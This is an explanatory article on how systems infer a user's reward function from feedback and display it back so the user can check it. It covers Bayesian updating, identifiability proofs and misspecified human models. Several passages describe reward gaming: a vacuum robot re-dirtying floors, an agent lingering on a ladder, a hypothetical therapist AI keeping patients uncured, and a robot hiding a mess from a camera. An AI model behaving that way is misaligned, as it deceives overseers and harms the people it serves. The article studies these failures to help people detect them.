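# Learning a user's reward function from feedback and explaining it so the user can check it

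## How a system learns a user's reward and shows it back

Reward learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a system works out what a person wants from what the person does. The person may demonstrate a task, choose between two attempts at it, push a robot's arm aside or approve a plan. The system uses this feedback to infer a reward function, a rule that scores situations or behaviour by how much the person wants them, and then acts to score well. Some systems also show the inferred reward to the person, in words, pictures or sample behaviour, so that the person can find and correct mistakes.

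Designers use reward learning because people are bad at writing reward functions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for each act of cleaning up dirt, and so does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) attributes part of the difficulty to users often having only an implicit understanding of what they want. For example, few people could write a formula for carrying a cup of coffee well, though most can recognise when it is done. Learning from feedback avoids this problem, but it produces a formula that no person wrote and that the user has usually never seen.

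### Features, weights and rewards

For example, a robot arm might carry a cup of coffee across a desk with a laptop on it. At each moment the arm and the objects around it are in some situation, s. A trajectory is a sequence of situations and actions, such as one complete carry from the coffee machine to the user. A policy is the rule the robot uses to choose its actions.

A feature is a measurable aspect of a situation that the reward may depend on. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) simulates a version of the coffee task with four features that matter to the simulated user: horizontal distance to the laptop, height above the table, horizontal distance to the person, and uprightness, computed by projecting the gripper's vertical axis onto the true vertical. The scene also contains an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, which the user does not care about.

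A weight is a number that sets how much a feature counts in the reward, and in which direction. The simplest reward function multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Here φ(s) is the list of feature values in situation s and w is the list of weights. The apple has a weight of zero. The reward of a whole trajectory is the sum of the rewards of its situations, so adding up the features first and then applying the weights gives the same result. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this linear form for tasks such as driving, where it is hard to write down how a driver trades one aim off against another. A person checking a learned reward can read this form easily, because it has one number for the laptop and another for the tilt of the cup. Many newer systems replace the weighted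 sum with a neural network, which captures more kinds of preference but gives the user nothing as easy to read.

Designers write the list of features by hand, train a model to find it, or ask a language model for it. Merker and colleagues assume that a candidate list is available. This is a big assumption, because if no feature measures where the laptop is, the robot can't learn from feedback to keep away from it.

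Leike and colleagues distinguish a reward function, which describes what to achieve, from a policy, which describes how to achieve it. Someone who understands the reward therefore knows what the system is aiming at, even in situations where nobody has watched it act. The distinction also matters for judging whether a system is aligned with its user. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) defines a robot as exactly aligned if its policy is optimal under the human's reward function, so the robot's weights need not match the user's exactly. A robot with weights of 0.50 and 0.50 may carry every cup just as a user with weights of 0.45 and 0.55 would like. Here, a learned reward counts as misaligned when its difference from the user's reward makes the system's behaviour worse.

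### What each kind of feedback tells the system

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that the many kinds of feedback researchers had tried can all be treated as choices from a set of options, even when nobody laid the options out. To learn from such a choice, the system needs a list of what the person could have done and a translation of each option into robot behaviour. For example, a person who hits a robot's off switch could have left it running. Hitting the switch translates to the trajectory so far followed by standing still, and leaving the robot alone translates to the trajectory it was about to complete. Hitting the switch is therefore evidence that the person preferred the robot to stand still.

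| Feedback | Options open to the user | What the system infers |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two trajectories | The two on show | The chosen one has the higher reward |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the user could have shown | This one scores at or near the top |
| Correction, such as a push on the arm | Every push the user could have given | The altered trajectory beats those that other pushes would have produced |
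| Approval or disapproval | Approve, disapprove | The behaviour was better or worse than the user expected |
| Switching off | Switch off, leave running | Stopping beats carrying on |
| Instruction in words | Other things the user could have said | Behaviour that fits the instruction beats behaviour that fits the alternatives |
| Reward function written by hand | Other formulas the designer could have written | It leads to good behaviour in the settings the designer had in mind, and perhaps not elsewhere |

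The row on approval reflects experiments, cited by Jeon and colleagues, in which people rewarded and punished a learner relative to what they expected of it. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) reports a related finding from research on teaching, that people use feedback to communicate what they would like to see, not to hand out a reward. A system that counts "good" as +1 and "bad" as −1 and adds them up will misread such feedback.

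Kinds of feedback also differ in how much they reveal about the reward and how hard they are to give. A demonstration is consistent with fewer reward functions than a choice between two trajectories, because it shows a preference over many alternatives at once. But the user has to be able to produce it. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, note that an arm with several joints is hard to guide by hand, and that people want autonomous cars to drive more cautiously than they themselves drive. Choosing between two videos is much easier. When Jeon and colleagues let a simulated system decide which kind of feedback to request, demonstrations were the best choice early on, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning.

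### From an answer to a set of probabilities

People do not always pick the option they like better. They misread a video, or they see so little difference that the choice is close to a coin toss. The usual way to allow for this is the noisily rational model, also called Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that people pick better options more often, with a probability that grows exponentially with reward:

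P(user picks c) = exp(β·R(c)) / Σ exp(β·R(c′))

The sum runs over all the options c′ that the user had. The rationality parameter β sets how reliable the system assumes the user is. At β = 0, the user picks at random and the feedback carries no information. In the limit as β goes to infinity, the user always picks the best option, so the system can rule out every reward function that ranks the chosen option below another. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming only that the user's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available reward. A wider margin gives a smaller β.

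The system starts with a probability for each candidate set of weights. After each choice it multiplies every candidate's probability by the chance that a user with those weights would have made that choice, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P(w | choice) ∝ P(choice | w) × P(w)

This is Bayes' rule, and the updated probabilities are the posterior.

In the coffee task, suppose two features matter, uprightness and distance from the laptop, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot shows the user two ways to carry the cup. Option X keeps the cup nearly upright but passes close to the laptop, with features (0.9, 0.2). Option Y tilts the cup a little more but stays well clear of the laptop, with features (0.7, 0.8). The system considers two candidates for the user's weights, A = (1, 0), where only uprightness counts, and B = (0.5, 0.5), where both features count equally. It starts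 with a probability of 0.5 for each candidate and sets β to 5.

| Candidate weights | Reward of X | Reward of Y | Chance that the user picks Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0) | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1 / (1 + e¹) = 0.27 |
| B = (0.5, 0.5) | 0.55 | 0.75 | 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73 |

When the user picks Y, the probability of B rises from 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27), or 0.73. A second answer of the same kind raises it to 0.73² / (0.73² + 0.27²), or 0.88.

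Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that once the teaching is over, a robot in this position does best by maximising the average of the candidate rewards, weighted by these probabilities. At the start, X and Y both average 0.725. Y leads by 0.09 after the first answer and by 0.15 after the second.

The system's confidence depends on β, an assumption about the user, as well as on what the user did. The first answer would have moved B only to 0.55 with β = 1, but above 0.9999 with β = 50.

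A real system also needs to consider far more than two candidates, and a single answer can't settle which is right. For positive weights, Y beats X whenever the laptop's weight is more than a third of the weight on uprightness. Picking Y is evidence that the user's weights meet this condition, though not proof, because answers are noisy. It still leaves open every weighting that does, from that of a user who cares moderately about the laptop to that of one who would accept coffee all over the floor as long as the laptop stayed dry. More questions narrow the possibilities further, though there are proofs that some ambiguity can remain.

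A different problem arises when the user pays more attention to some features than to others. In an earlier paper, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu describe a user who demonstrates the coffee task while concentrating on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions. The arm passes the laptop at a different distance each time, and afterwards the robot reliably keeps the cup level but goes uncomfortably close to the laptop. They model this by giving each feature its own rationality parameter βᵢ, so the exponent contains the products βᵢwᵢφᵢ. The product is close to zero if the user wasn't attending to the feature (βᵢ near zero) or doesn't care about it (wᵢ near zero), so the demonstrations can't be used to distinguish the two cases. The laptop is then an underspecified feature, meaning that it matters to the user but the feedback provides little information about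 it. The user could clarify this in one sentence if they had reason to think the robot needed it.

### The return channel

When a system learns a reward from a user, three things can differ: the user's reward, the system's estimate of it, and the user's belief about that estimate. In *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), who tested the idea in a game with robot scouts, distinguish the gap between the user's reward and the estimate from the gap between the estimate and what the user believes it to be. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey represent the user's reward as a list of weights, the robot's estimate as a probability distribution over such lists, and the user's belief as a distribution over what the robot might have learned.

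Feedback is meant to narrow the gap between the user's reward and the robot's estimate of it. Oversight also depends on the gap between that estimate and what the user believes the robot has learned, because the user acts on that belief when deciding whether to keep teaching and when to let the robot work alone. Huang (2019), in *Optimizing for Robot Transparency*, points out that people need an accurate picture of a robot to know when not to rely on it.

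The coffee example can go wrong in this way even when the feedback is accurate. Suppose the user's true weights are B, so that the laptop matters as much as the tilt of the cup. The robot asks five questions, each with two options that pass the laptop at the same distance and differ only in uprightness (0.9 against 0.6). The user picks the more upright option every time, which is the right answer under both A and B. But A makes that answer more likely (0.82 against 0.68), since under A only uprightness counts. The five answers raise the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.72, and the robot now prefers X, the route close to the laptop. The user answered truthfully with the laptop in mind throughout, so they may well assume the robot has learned that the laptop matters, and if they do, they will approve it for work. Showing them the two weights or the planned route would have given them a chance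 to object.

Users can also misjudge a good estimate. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey imagine a robot that has learned where to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. The most informative question about height compares a low trajectory that stacks the dishes with a high one that does not. People who see this question conclude that the robot still hasn't learned where to stack the dishes. They may then keep teaching it what it has already learned, or refuse to let it handle the dishes.

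People seem to read a robot's questions this way. The same researchers showed 50 online participants videos of a robot arm asking questions as it learned three preferences, and asked them to rate how well it had learned each one. Participants gave lower ratings to the preferences the robot was unsure about than to those it had learned. In this survey, the robot had chosen its questions to reveal its learning, and it had only three preferences to convey. In the researchers' simulations and in-person studies, questions chosen purely for the information the robot would gain revealed no more about its learning than random questions did.

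A reward explanation is any presentation of a learned reward meant to help a person understand it. Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, divide the methods into implicit and explicit ones. With implicit methods, the user works out what the robot has learned by watching it practise or ask questions. With explicit methods, the system extracts information from its model and shows it, for instance by highlighting on a screen the places the robot has learned to reach. A rollout shows the behaviour that a learned reward produces. Viewers don't need to know about features or weights to follow it, but it covers only the situations it shows.

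A system can also explain itself in sentences, as the robot does in Merker and colleagues' first study: "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop." In their later study, every question comes with a similar message and a request to concentrate on the features it names. The system then sets β to zero for the other features, which means it interprets the answer as if the user had ignored them. A user who skips the message and judges the whole trajectory will therefore give answers that the system misinterprets.

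The three-part picture treats the user's reward as fixed. In *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) argue that people's aims and expectations shift in response to what a system does, and that a system that can improve a person's state of mind can use the same means to worsen it. On their view, showing the user the estimated reward could change the reward that the system is trying to estimate.

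### Where the idea came from

Work on learning a user's reward is older than work on explaining it back. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) gave the learning problem a standard form. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for good behaviour, while inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour, assumes it is optimal, and looks for the reward function behind it. Information flows only from the person to the system, which watches them act as they would anyway.

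Hadfield-Menell and colleagues objected that demonstrating a task efficiently is a poor way to teach. Someone who makes coffee efficiently in front of a robot never shows it where the spare beans are. The researchers recast the problem as a two-player game called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Only the human knows the reward function, but both players receive the human's reward. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without a separate rule telling them to.

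In their toy example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51. Acting alone, the human would make two staples, worth 1.02. But the robot would take this as a sign of a clear preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, which is worth 0.02 less, the robot can learn that the two are nearly equal in value and make 50 of each, worth 50. The researchers proved that the behaviour that would be best in isolation is sometimes not the best for teaching the robot, even when the robot expects expert behaviour.

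They also proved that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current situation and the robot's belief about the reward. The best way for the human to teach therefore depends on what the robot currently believes. In the game, the human can work out that belief because the human knows exactly how the robot learns. A real user doesn't, and has to guess the belief unless the robot displays it. This makes the result a strong argument for showing users what the robot has learned, although the paper did not use it that way.

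Sanneman and Shah (2023) named the two-way version in *Transparent Value Alignment*. Sanneman's doctoral thesis of the same title (2023) proposes that the system infer the person's goals through interaction and give the person direct, explicit feedback about what it has inferred, so that the person can teach more efficiently. The thesis also distinguishes feature alignment, in which the person and the system have similar features and weights, from policy alignment, in which their rewards lead to similar behaviour. A person might understand one but not the other, which matters when choosing what to display. Tsoi and colleagues still describe the dominant methods in 2026 as one-way, from person to system.

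### Kinds of evidence

Proofs can partly settle whether such a loop works by showing what an ideal learner could infer from a given kind of feedback, and so how much is left for the user to catch. Measurements of real feedback test whether people choose as the noisily rational model assumes, and show how many answers a system needs.

Tests with simulated users, programs that stand in for people, are cheaper than tests with people. Researchers know a simulated user's reward exactly, so they can measure the error in the system's estimate. But such a program often answers by the same formula that the system uses to interpret the answers, as in Merker and colleagues' simulations, and it is built to use whatever information the explanation highlights. It therefore cannot show that a person would read the explanation correctly. Showing that requires controlled experiments that compare people who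 see an explanation with people who do not. Understanding a displayed reward, teaching better because of it and noticing that it is wrong are separate outcomes, and success at one does not guarantee the others. There has been little work of this sort. A literature review, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), singles out two studies in which people explored parts of a system or interacted with it to assess alignment, and one of those was mainly about trust.

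Language models and other systems in everyday use provide another kind of evidence, because their users pursue their own aims rather than tasks set by an experimenter. But nobody has a record of these users' true rewards, so it is hard to tell how far off the system's estimate was or whether the user was right to accept it.

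## Proofs about what feedback can reveal

In the coffee task, two answers left the robot 88% sure of one set of weights. More answers would have made it surer, but they can't remove every kind of uncertainty. Researchers have proved that no amount of feedback can distinguish certain reward functions, and that a system with a slightly wrong model of how people choose can learn a badly wrong reward function. Most of these proofs assume unlimited feedback, so the same limits apply to a robot with only twenty answers.

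### Different rewards, same behaviour

Planning over several steps also requires a discount γ, a number between 0 and 1. Reward that arrives one step later counts γ times as much, and reward two steps later γ² times as much. The proofs also let the reward, written R(s, a, s′), depend on the situation s, the action a, and the situation s′ that follows.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which changes to a reward function leave the best policy as it was. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is one. Another is potential shaping. Pick any number Φ(s) for each situation, called its potential, and set

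R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The system now earns a bonus of γΦ for entering a situation and loses Φ for leaving it. The loss comes one step later, so the discount shrinks it to exactly the size of the bonus, and the two cancel on every route. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, no other change to the reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

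*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates shaping with three situations. In a coffee version of this layout, the robot starts at the coffee machine. It can carry the cup straight to the user, passing close to the laptop, or go to a side table first and then to the user. The discount factor is 0.9.

| Potential of the side table | Machine to side table | Side table to user | Machine straight to user | Value of the detour |
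|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original reward) | 0 | 10 | 6 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| 20 | 18 | −10 | 6 | 18 − 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| −30 | −27 | 40 | 6 | −27 + 0.9 × 40 = 9 |

The detour scores 9 and the direct route scores 6 in every row, so a robot with any of these rewards behaves the same way, even though the second row seems to punish it for delivering the coffee. Demonstrations can't distinguish the rows either. The gap between the routes is always 3, so even a noisily rational user would make the same mistakes at the same rate under all three.

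### What demonstrations and comparisons leave open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what remains undetermined after unlimited feedback of several kinds. Besides shaping, they describe a second way rewards can be equivalent when an action has uncertain results. Suppose that when the robot puts the cup down, it lands on the coaster half the time and on the bare desk half the time. Rewards of 4 for the coaster and 0 for the desk average 2, and so do rewards of −96 and 100. Someone who chooses by average reward will act the same way under both.

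| Unlimited feedback of this kind | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a perfect expert | Nearly everything except which actions are best in the situations the expert visits |
| Demonstrations by a noisily rational user | Potential shaping, shifts of reward between chance results, and steps that nobody can reach |
| Noisily rational choices between whole trajectories | Shaping that gives every starting point the same potential, and steps that nobody can reach |
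| Noisily rational choices between fragments of trajectories | Only steps that cannot happen |
| Error-free choices between fragments | At least the overall scale and, in some environments, everything about possible steps except the order of their rewards and which are zero |

In the last two rows, the user who makes mistakes reveals more than the one who doesn't, because how often they make mistakes shows how much better one fragment is than the other. If a user picks the better fragment 73% of the time, the gap in reward is small, and if they pick it 99% of the time, the gap is large. A user who never makes mistakes picks the better fragment every time in both cases. Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise in the user's choices, and on the user having answered each question many times.

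Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the robot only needs the best policy for the environment where it learned, because most of these sources determine enough about the reward to find that policy. Error-free comparisons are an exception, because they rank the options without showing how much better one is than another. Suppose the robot can take a sure reward of 5 or toss a coin for either 0 or a reward larger than 5. The ranking is the same whether the larger reward is 6 or 60, but the coin toss is better on average only if it is 60.

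Reward functions that give the same averages can disagree once the environment changes. Suppose a better gripper lands the cup on the coaster 90% of the time. With rewards of 4 and 0, putting the cup down is now worth 3.6, up from 2. With rewards of −96 and 100, it is worth −76.4, so the robot will avoid putting the cup down. Skalse and colleagues proved that, in general, the learned reward can give any average value to an action whose results have changed. This applies to any method that learns only from the averages, which includes most learning from demonstrations.

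The theorem applies only if the reward depends on how an action turns out. This kind of ambiguity can't arise when the reward depends only on the current situation, as the weighted sum in the coffee task does, and limiting the reward to a short list of features also rules out most potential shaping. But, as Skalse and Abate point out for restrictions in general, the user's true reward must then be among those the system considers. Feedback from several environments can also reduce the ambiguity.

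### Wants and mistakes

These results all assume that the system knows how the user turns wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. Their system has to infer both the reward and the user's planner, which is the rule, biases included, that turns the reward into behaviour. They otherwise make the task as easy as possible by assuming that the system already knows what the user would do in every situation.

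Their argument begins with the fact that any reward fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Take a user who always carries the cup within ten centimetres of the laptop:

| Explanation | What the user wants | How the user plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The cup well away from the laptop | Sensibly, but misjudges distances |
| 2 | Nothing | Follows a fixed habit |
| 3 | To make exactly the movements they make | Takes whichever action pays most at once |
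| 4 | To avoid exactly the movements they make | Takes whichever action pays least at once |
| 5 | The opposite of everything in explanation 1 | Plans as in explanation 1, but for the opposite of what they want |

All five predict the same behaviour everywhere, so watching the user in new kitchens won't distinguish them, though it might distinguish some of the equivalent rewards above. Being cautious won't protect the system either. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from work on corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever policy the system follows, some reward makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

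Armstrong and Mindermann next argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as a scientist normally would when many fit, doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation. Applying an explanation's planner to its reward yields the user's policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of that policy. Explanations 2, 3 and 4 consist of the policy plus a few lines of code, so they are among the shortest possible. Explanation 5 is explanation 1 with two minus signs added, so the two are nearly the same length. These results hold in any programming language that can express such operations briefly, as ordinary ones can.

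For the last step, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, but they label this a conjecture. A full account of someone's biases has to give their exact sizes and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to settle what counts as a mistake, although cultures differ on this and individuals change their minds. If the conjecture is right, a system that looks only for the simplest explanation will prefer an absurd one to the true one.

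The usual reply, which Armstrong and Mindermann also make, is that nobody needs to start with so few assumptions. People regularly read each other's wishes and errors and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Quite weak assumptions rule out most of the explanations in the table. Assuming that people want something rules out explanation 2. Assuming that they do better than chance at getting it rules out 4 and 5, and assuming that they care about things like dry laptops more than about particular arm movements rules out 3. But the table omits the alternative that matters most in practice, a user who sees distances accurately and doesn't mind the laptop. To tell this user from the one in explanation 1, the system needs to know how well people judge distances.

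Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used simulated people with known biases to test how much it helps a system to know a person's bias. When the system had the right model of the bias, irrational behaviour sometimes revealed more about the reward than rational behaviour did. Treating everyone as noisily rational worsened its inferences about the reward by much more than any difference between one bias and another. For example, one simulated person looks only a few steps ahead, so they walk to a nearby reward without noticing another further off. A system that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

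### When the model of the user is slightly wrong

A system therefore needs a model of its user's mistakes, and no such model will be perfect. In an earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate worked out which errors the common models tolerate, again assuming unlimited demonstrations. A system that assumes perfect behaviour tolerates no errors. One that assumes noisy rationality still finds the best policy if the user's most frequent actions in every situation are the best ones, so it can handle random wobbles of the cup but not a habit of steering too close to the laptop.

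The noisily rational model must be right about everything except β to rank all policies correctly, rather than only find the best one. The value of β greatly affected the robot's confidence after a single answer, but with enough demonstrations, a wrong β no longer affects the ranking.

None of the common models is robust to a wrong discount or a wrong belief about what actions lead to. In 2022 Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount would give a nearly correct reward, but in 2024 they proved that this is not guaranteed. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale where 0 means that the rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 means that they rank them in opposite order, and about 0.5 means that they are unrelated. If the assumed discount differs from the user's at all, the distance between the learned reward and the user's cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5.

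The side table shows why. If it has a potential of −300, the first leg of the detour earns −270 and the second earns 310. At a discount of 0.9 the detour is still worth 9, and a user with this discount behaves as they would under the original reward. But if the robot uses a discount of 0.89, the detour is worth 8.9 under the original reward and 5.9 under the shaped one, which is less than the 6 for going straight past the laptop. The two rewards now favour different routes, and the robot can't tell from the user's behaviour which reward is right. If the discounts are closer together, a potential of larger magnitude has the same effect.

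Wrong beliefs about the physical world cause similar problems. Skalse and Abate describe a grid with a slippery floor, where a step to the right ends up straight right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. One reward function might give 1 for each of these results. Another might give -1 for going straight right and 2 for either diagonal, which also averages 1. If leftward steps slip in the same way and their rewards have the opposite signs, nobody could tell the two reward functions apart by watching behaviour on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, the robot would go right under the first and left under the second.

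They also show that small errors in the observed behaviour can lead to a learned reward that ranks policies in the opposite order from the user's. Someone with a very faint wish to keep the cup away from the laptop acts almost exactly like someone with a very faint wish to bring it closer, but the two rank policies in opposite order. A longer treatment, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), suggests that the results on wrong discounts and wrong physics will hold for most models of user behaviour.

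Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful, although they begin with a bad case. When actions are continuous, for any set of demonstrations, some possible user differs arbitrarily little from the system's model, yet the squared distance between that user's true reward and the inferred one is more than half its maximum. They construct this user by changing the behaviour at exactly the actions in the data and almost nowhere else, and they think real people are unlikely to be like this.

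Their positive theorem excludes such users by requiring the probability of each action to depend smoothly on the reward, in a technical sense called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make vanilla popular again. Under this condition

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average gap between the model and the user

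where the gap is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and c is larger the more strongly the condition holds. Halving the gap halves the bound. Hong and colleagues show that the gap is itself at most proportional to the error in the discount, which seems to contradict Skalse and Abate. The bound can be very loose, though. With four actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discounts of 0.9 and 0.89, it allows a gap of 7.3, when the gap between a certain choice and a completely random one among four actions is only 1.4.

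They checked the pattern in simulations and then with ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players' pooled play, then gradually changed the system's model of the user from a near-perfect pilot towards this imitation. The system's estimate of what the players wanted improved as the model did. But the system had to estimate only one number, the position of the landing pad, so equivalent rewards were unlikely to arise.

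The two sets of theorems are compatible, because Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward fits the data best, while Skalse and Abate build their counterexamples from rewards that fit equally well. Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by the distance between the numbers in two reward functions, since two rewards can be close in this sense and still rank policies in opposite order. But their theorems concern the worst case. A single bad pair of rewards is enough to break a guarantee, even if it includes a reward as odd as −270 for going to a side table, and the theorems don't establish how often a learner would end up with such a pair. Hong and colleagues' result is probably the better guide for a robot with a few features that cover what the user cares about. Skalse and Abate's results are more of a concern for a neural network that learns a reward in one setting and applies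 it in another.

### What people see and what they expect

The model of the user can be wrong in two further ways, even when the user is sensible. One is that the user sees only part of what the robot did. Suppose the user compares two carries on a video that shows the desk but not the floor. One carry is slow and clean, and the other is fast but spills coffee on the floor. The user sees a dry desk both times and picks the fast carry.

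Suppose speed is worth 1 for the fast carry and 0.6 for the slow one, and the system considers two candidate rewards, C and D. A spill on the floor subtracts 1 under C and nothing under D. With β at 5, a user who saw everything would pick the fast carry with probability 0.05 under C and 0.88 under D. If a user who never saw the floor honestly picks the fast carry once, a system that assumes they saw everything raises the probability of D from 0.5 to 0.95. It then concludes that the user probably doesn't mind coffee on the floor.

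If the system accounts for what the camera leaves out and for the user's assumption that the floor is dry, the answer has a probability of 0.88 under both candidates, so D stays at 0.5. The system then avoids the false conclusion, but it can't learn the right one from any number of such videos. It also has to model what the user suspects, because someone who has learned that fast carries tend to spill may reject a fast one that was clean. If the robot can influence what the camera shows, such feedback rewards it as much for hiding a mess as for not making one.

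The other problem is that people judge behaviour partly by what they expect it to lead to. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. A helpful assistant would cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them, but would look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes them and eats them for her health.

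The standard way to learn from comparisons assumes that people judge each clip by the total reward within it. Marklund and colleagues assume that people also add the value of the situation where the clip ends, meaning all the further reward they expect from there. They proved that if every comparison is between two single steps from the same starting point, and the comparisons link all the situations together, the standard method learns the value instead of the reward. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two. The value is whatever the person believes it to be, so if Alice trusts a useless supplement, the assistant will learn that she wants the supplement for its own sake.

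Their main example has three states. Waiting earns 0, the chore earns −1, and the payoff earns a large reward M. An agent that tries to leave the waiting state reaches the chore with a small probability ε at each step. From the chore it can stay or move on to the payoff, and after the payoff it goes back to waiting. If M is 20 and ε is 0.01, the best policy always moves on and averages 0.19 per step.

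Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the chore +1, because people like to see the agent get that far. Under this reward, staying at the chore earns 1 per step and moving on averages only 0.21. The agent therefore stays there forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. If the system has learned the value outright, this happens at the same ε for any M above about 1.01. Marklund and colleagues also proved that mixing in even a small fixed share of value has the same effect when M is large enough and ε small enough.

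Potential shaping also rewards agents for getting closer to a goal, but it does no such harm because it penalizes them for moving away. An agent that stays put receives a shaping reward of γΦ − Φ, which is slightly negative when Φ is positive, so shaping gives it no reason to linger.

Marklund and colleagues cite a similar case from an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. An agent with a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that keeps getting patients to resist a compulsion for one minute but never moves on to longer periods, because a cured patient would stop coming. They expect trouble when the most rewarding situations are hard to revisit and a situation that leads to them, but has little reward of its own, is easy to revisit.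 Their proof that a small share of value is enough covers only the three-situation example, and they think their exact definition of confusing reward with value is probably too strict for real systems.

### Reading a reward that has many equivalents

Skalse and Abate conclude that people should examine learned rewards carefully. In some of these cases, doing so would help a great deal. A user who sees a weight of zero on floor spills can object at once, though no number of desk videos would have revealed the problem. If the user steers too close to the laptop, they can explain that this was clumsiness. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the explanation is just more behaviour, so the system still has to assume, as most people already do about each other, that what people say they want is a better guide than how they steer.

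But a reward can look wrong when nothing is wrong with it. Suppose the robot has learned the reward in the second row of the side-table example, and shows the user that it assigns 18 to taking the cup to the side table and −10 to bringing it from there to the user. The user sensibly objects that a side table isn't worth 18 and changes that number to 0. The detour is now worth −9, so the robot carries the coffee straight past the laptop. The robot was behaving as the user wanted until the correction made its reward misaligned. Showing the user a simpler, equivalent reward would make this mistake less likely.

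A reward can also look right and still fail. A player who is asked whether it is good to reach the top of the ladder will say yes, because it is on the way to the key. To find the mistake, someone would have to ask the user whether they would want the agent at the top of the ladder even if it never got the key. A rollout would reveal this mistake quickly, since the agent never comes down. In the cup and coaster example, a rollout with the old gripper would not help, because equivalent rewards produce identical behaviour with that gripper. Someone would have to think of showing the user a rollout with the new one.

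## Measurements of how good human feedback is and how much is needed

The proofs show what can go wrong when a system has the wrong model of its user, but not how far real people depart from the usual models. Researchers have measured this mostly with small groups, simple tasks and a reward function that they had taught the participants. They have also tested how many answers a system needs from a user before it can act well on its estimate of the reward function.

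### What the methods assume about people

Most methods rely on five assumptions.

| Assumption | Why the system needs it | How it could fail in the coffee task |
|---|---|---|
| The user knows what they want | There is one reward function to find | The user has never thought about how near the laptop is too near |
| The user judges by reward alone | A choice between two clips reveals which earned more | The user picks the clip that seems to be leading somewhere good |
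| The user errs at random | Mistakes cancel out over many answers | The user always misjudges distances on the far side of the desk |
| The user is consistent over time | Early and late answers count equally | The user becomes stricter after the first spill |
| The user and the system share features | Everything the user cares about has a weight | The user dislikes the noise of the arm, which the robot doesn't measure |

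*Human-Robot Alignment through Interactivity and Interpretability* (2024) argues that robots that learn from people do badly outside the laboratory partly because researchers treat people as "oracles" without biases. It cites research showing that people's accounts of their actions often differ from what they do, and that experts may not rely on rules they could put into words. People who are good at the same task also do it differently. In one early study, commercial pilots flew so differently that learning a separate policy for each pilot was more practical than pooling their data.

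There is less evidence on whether users know what they want, because participants in the main experiments on choice first learn a reward function and then answer as if it were their own. This lets the researchers measure error exactly, but it removes any doubt the participants might have had about their own wishes.

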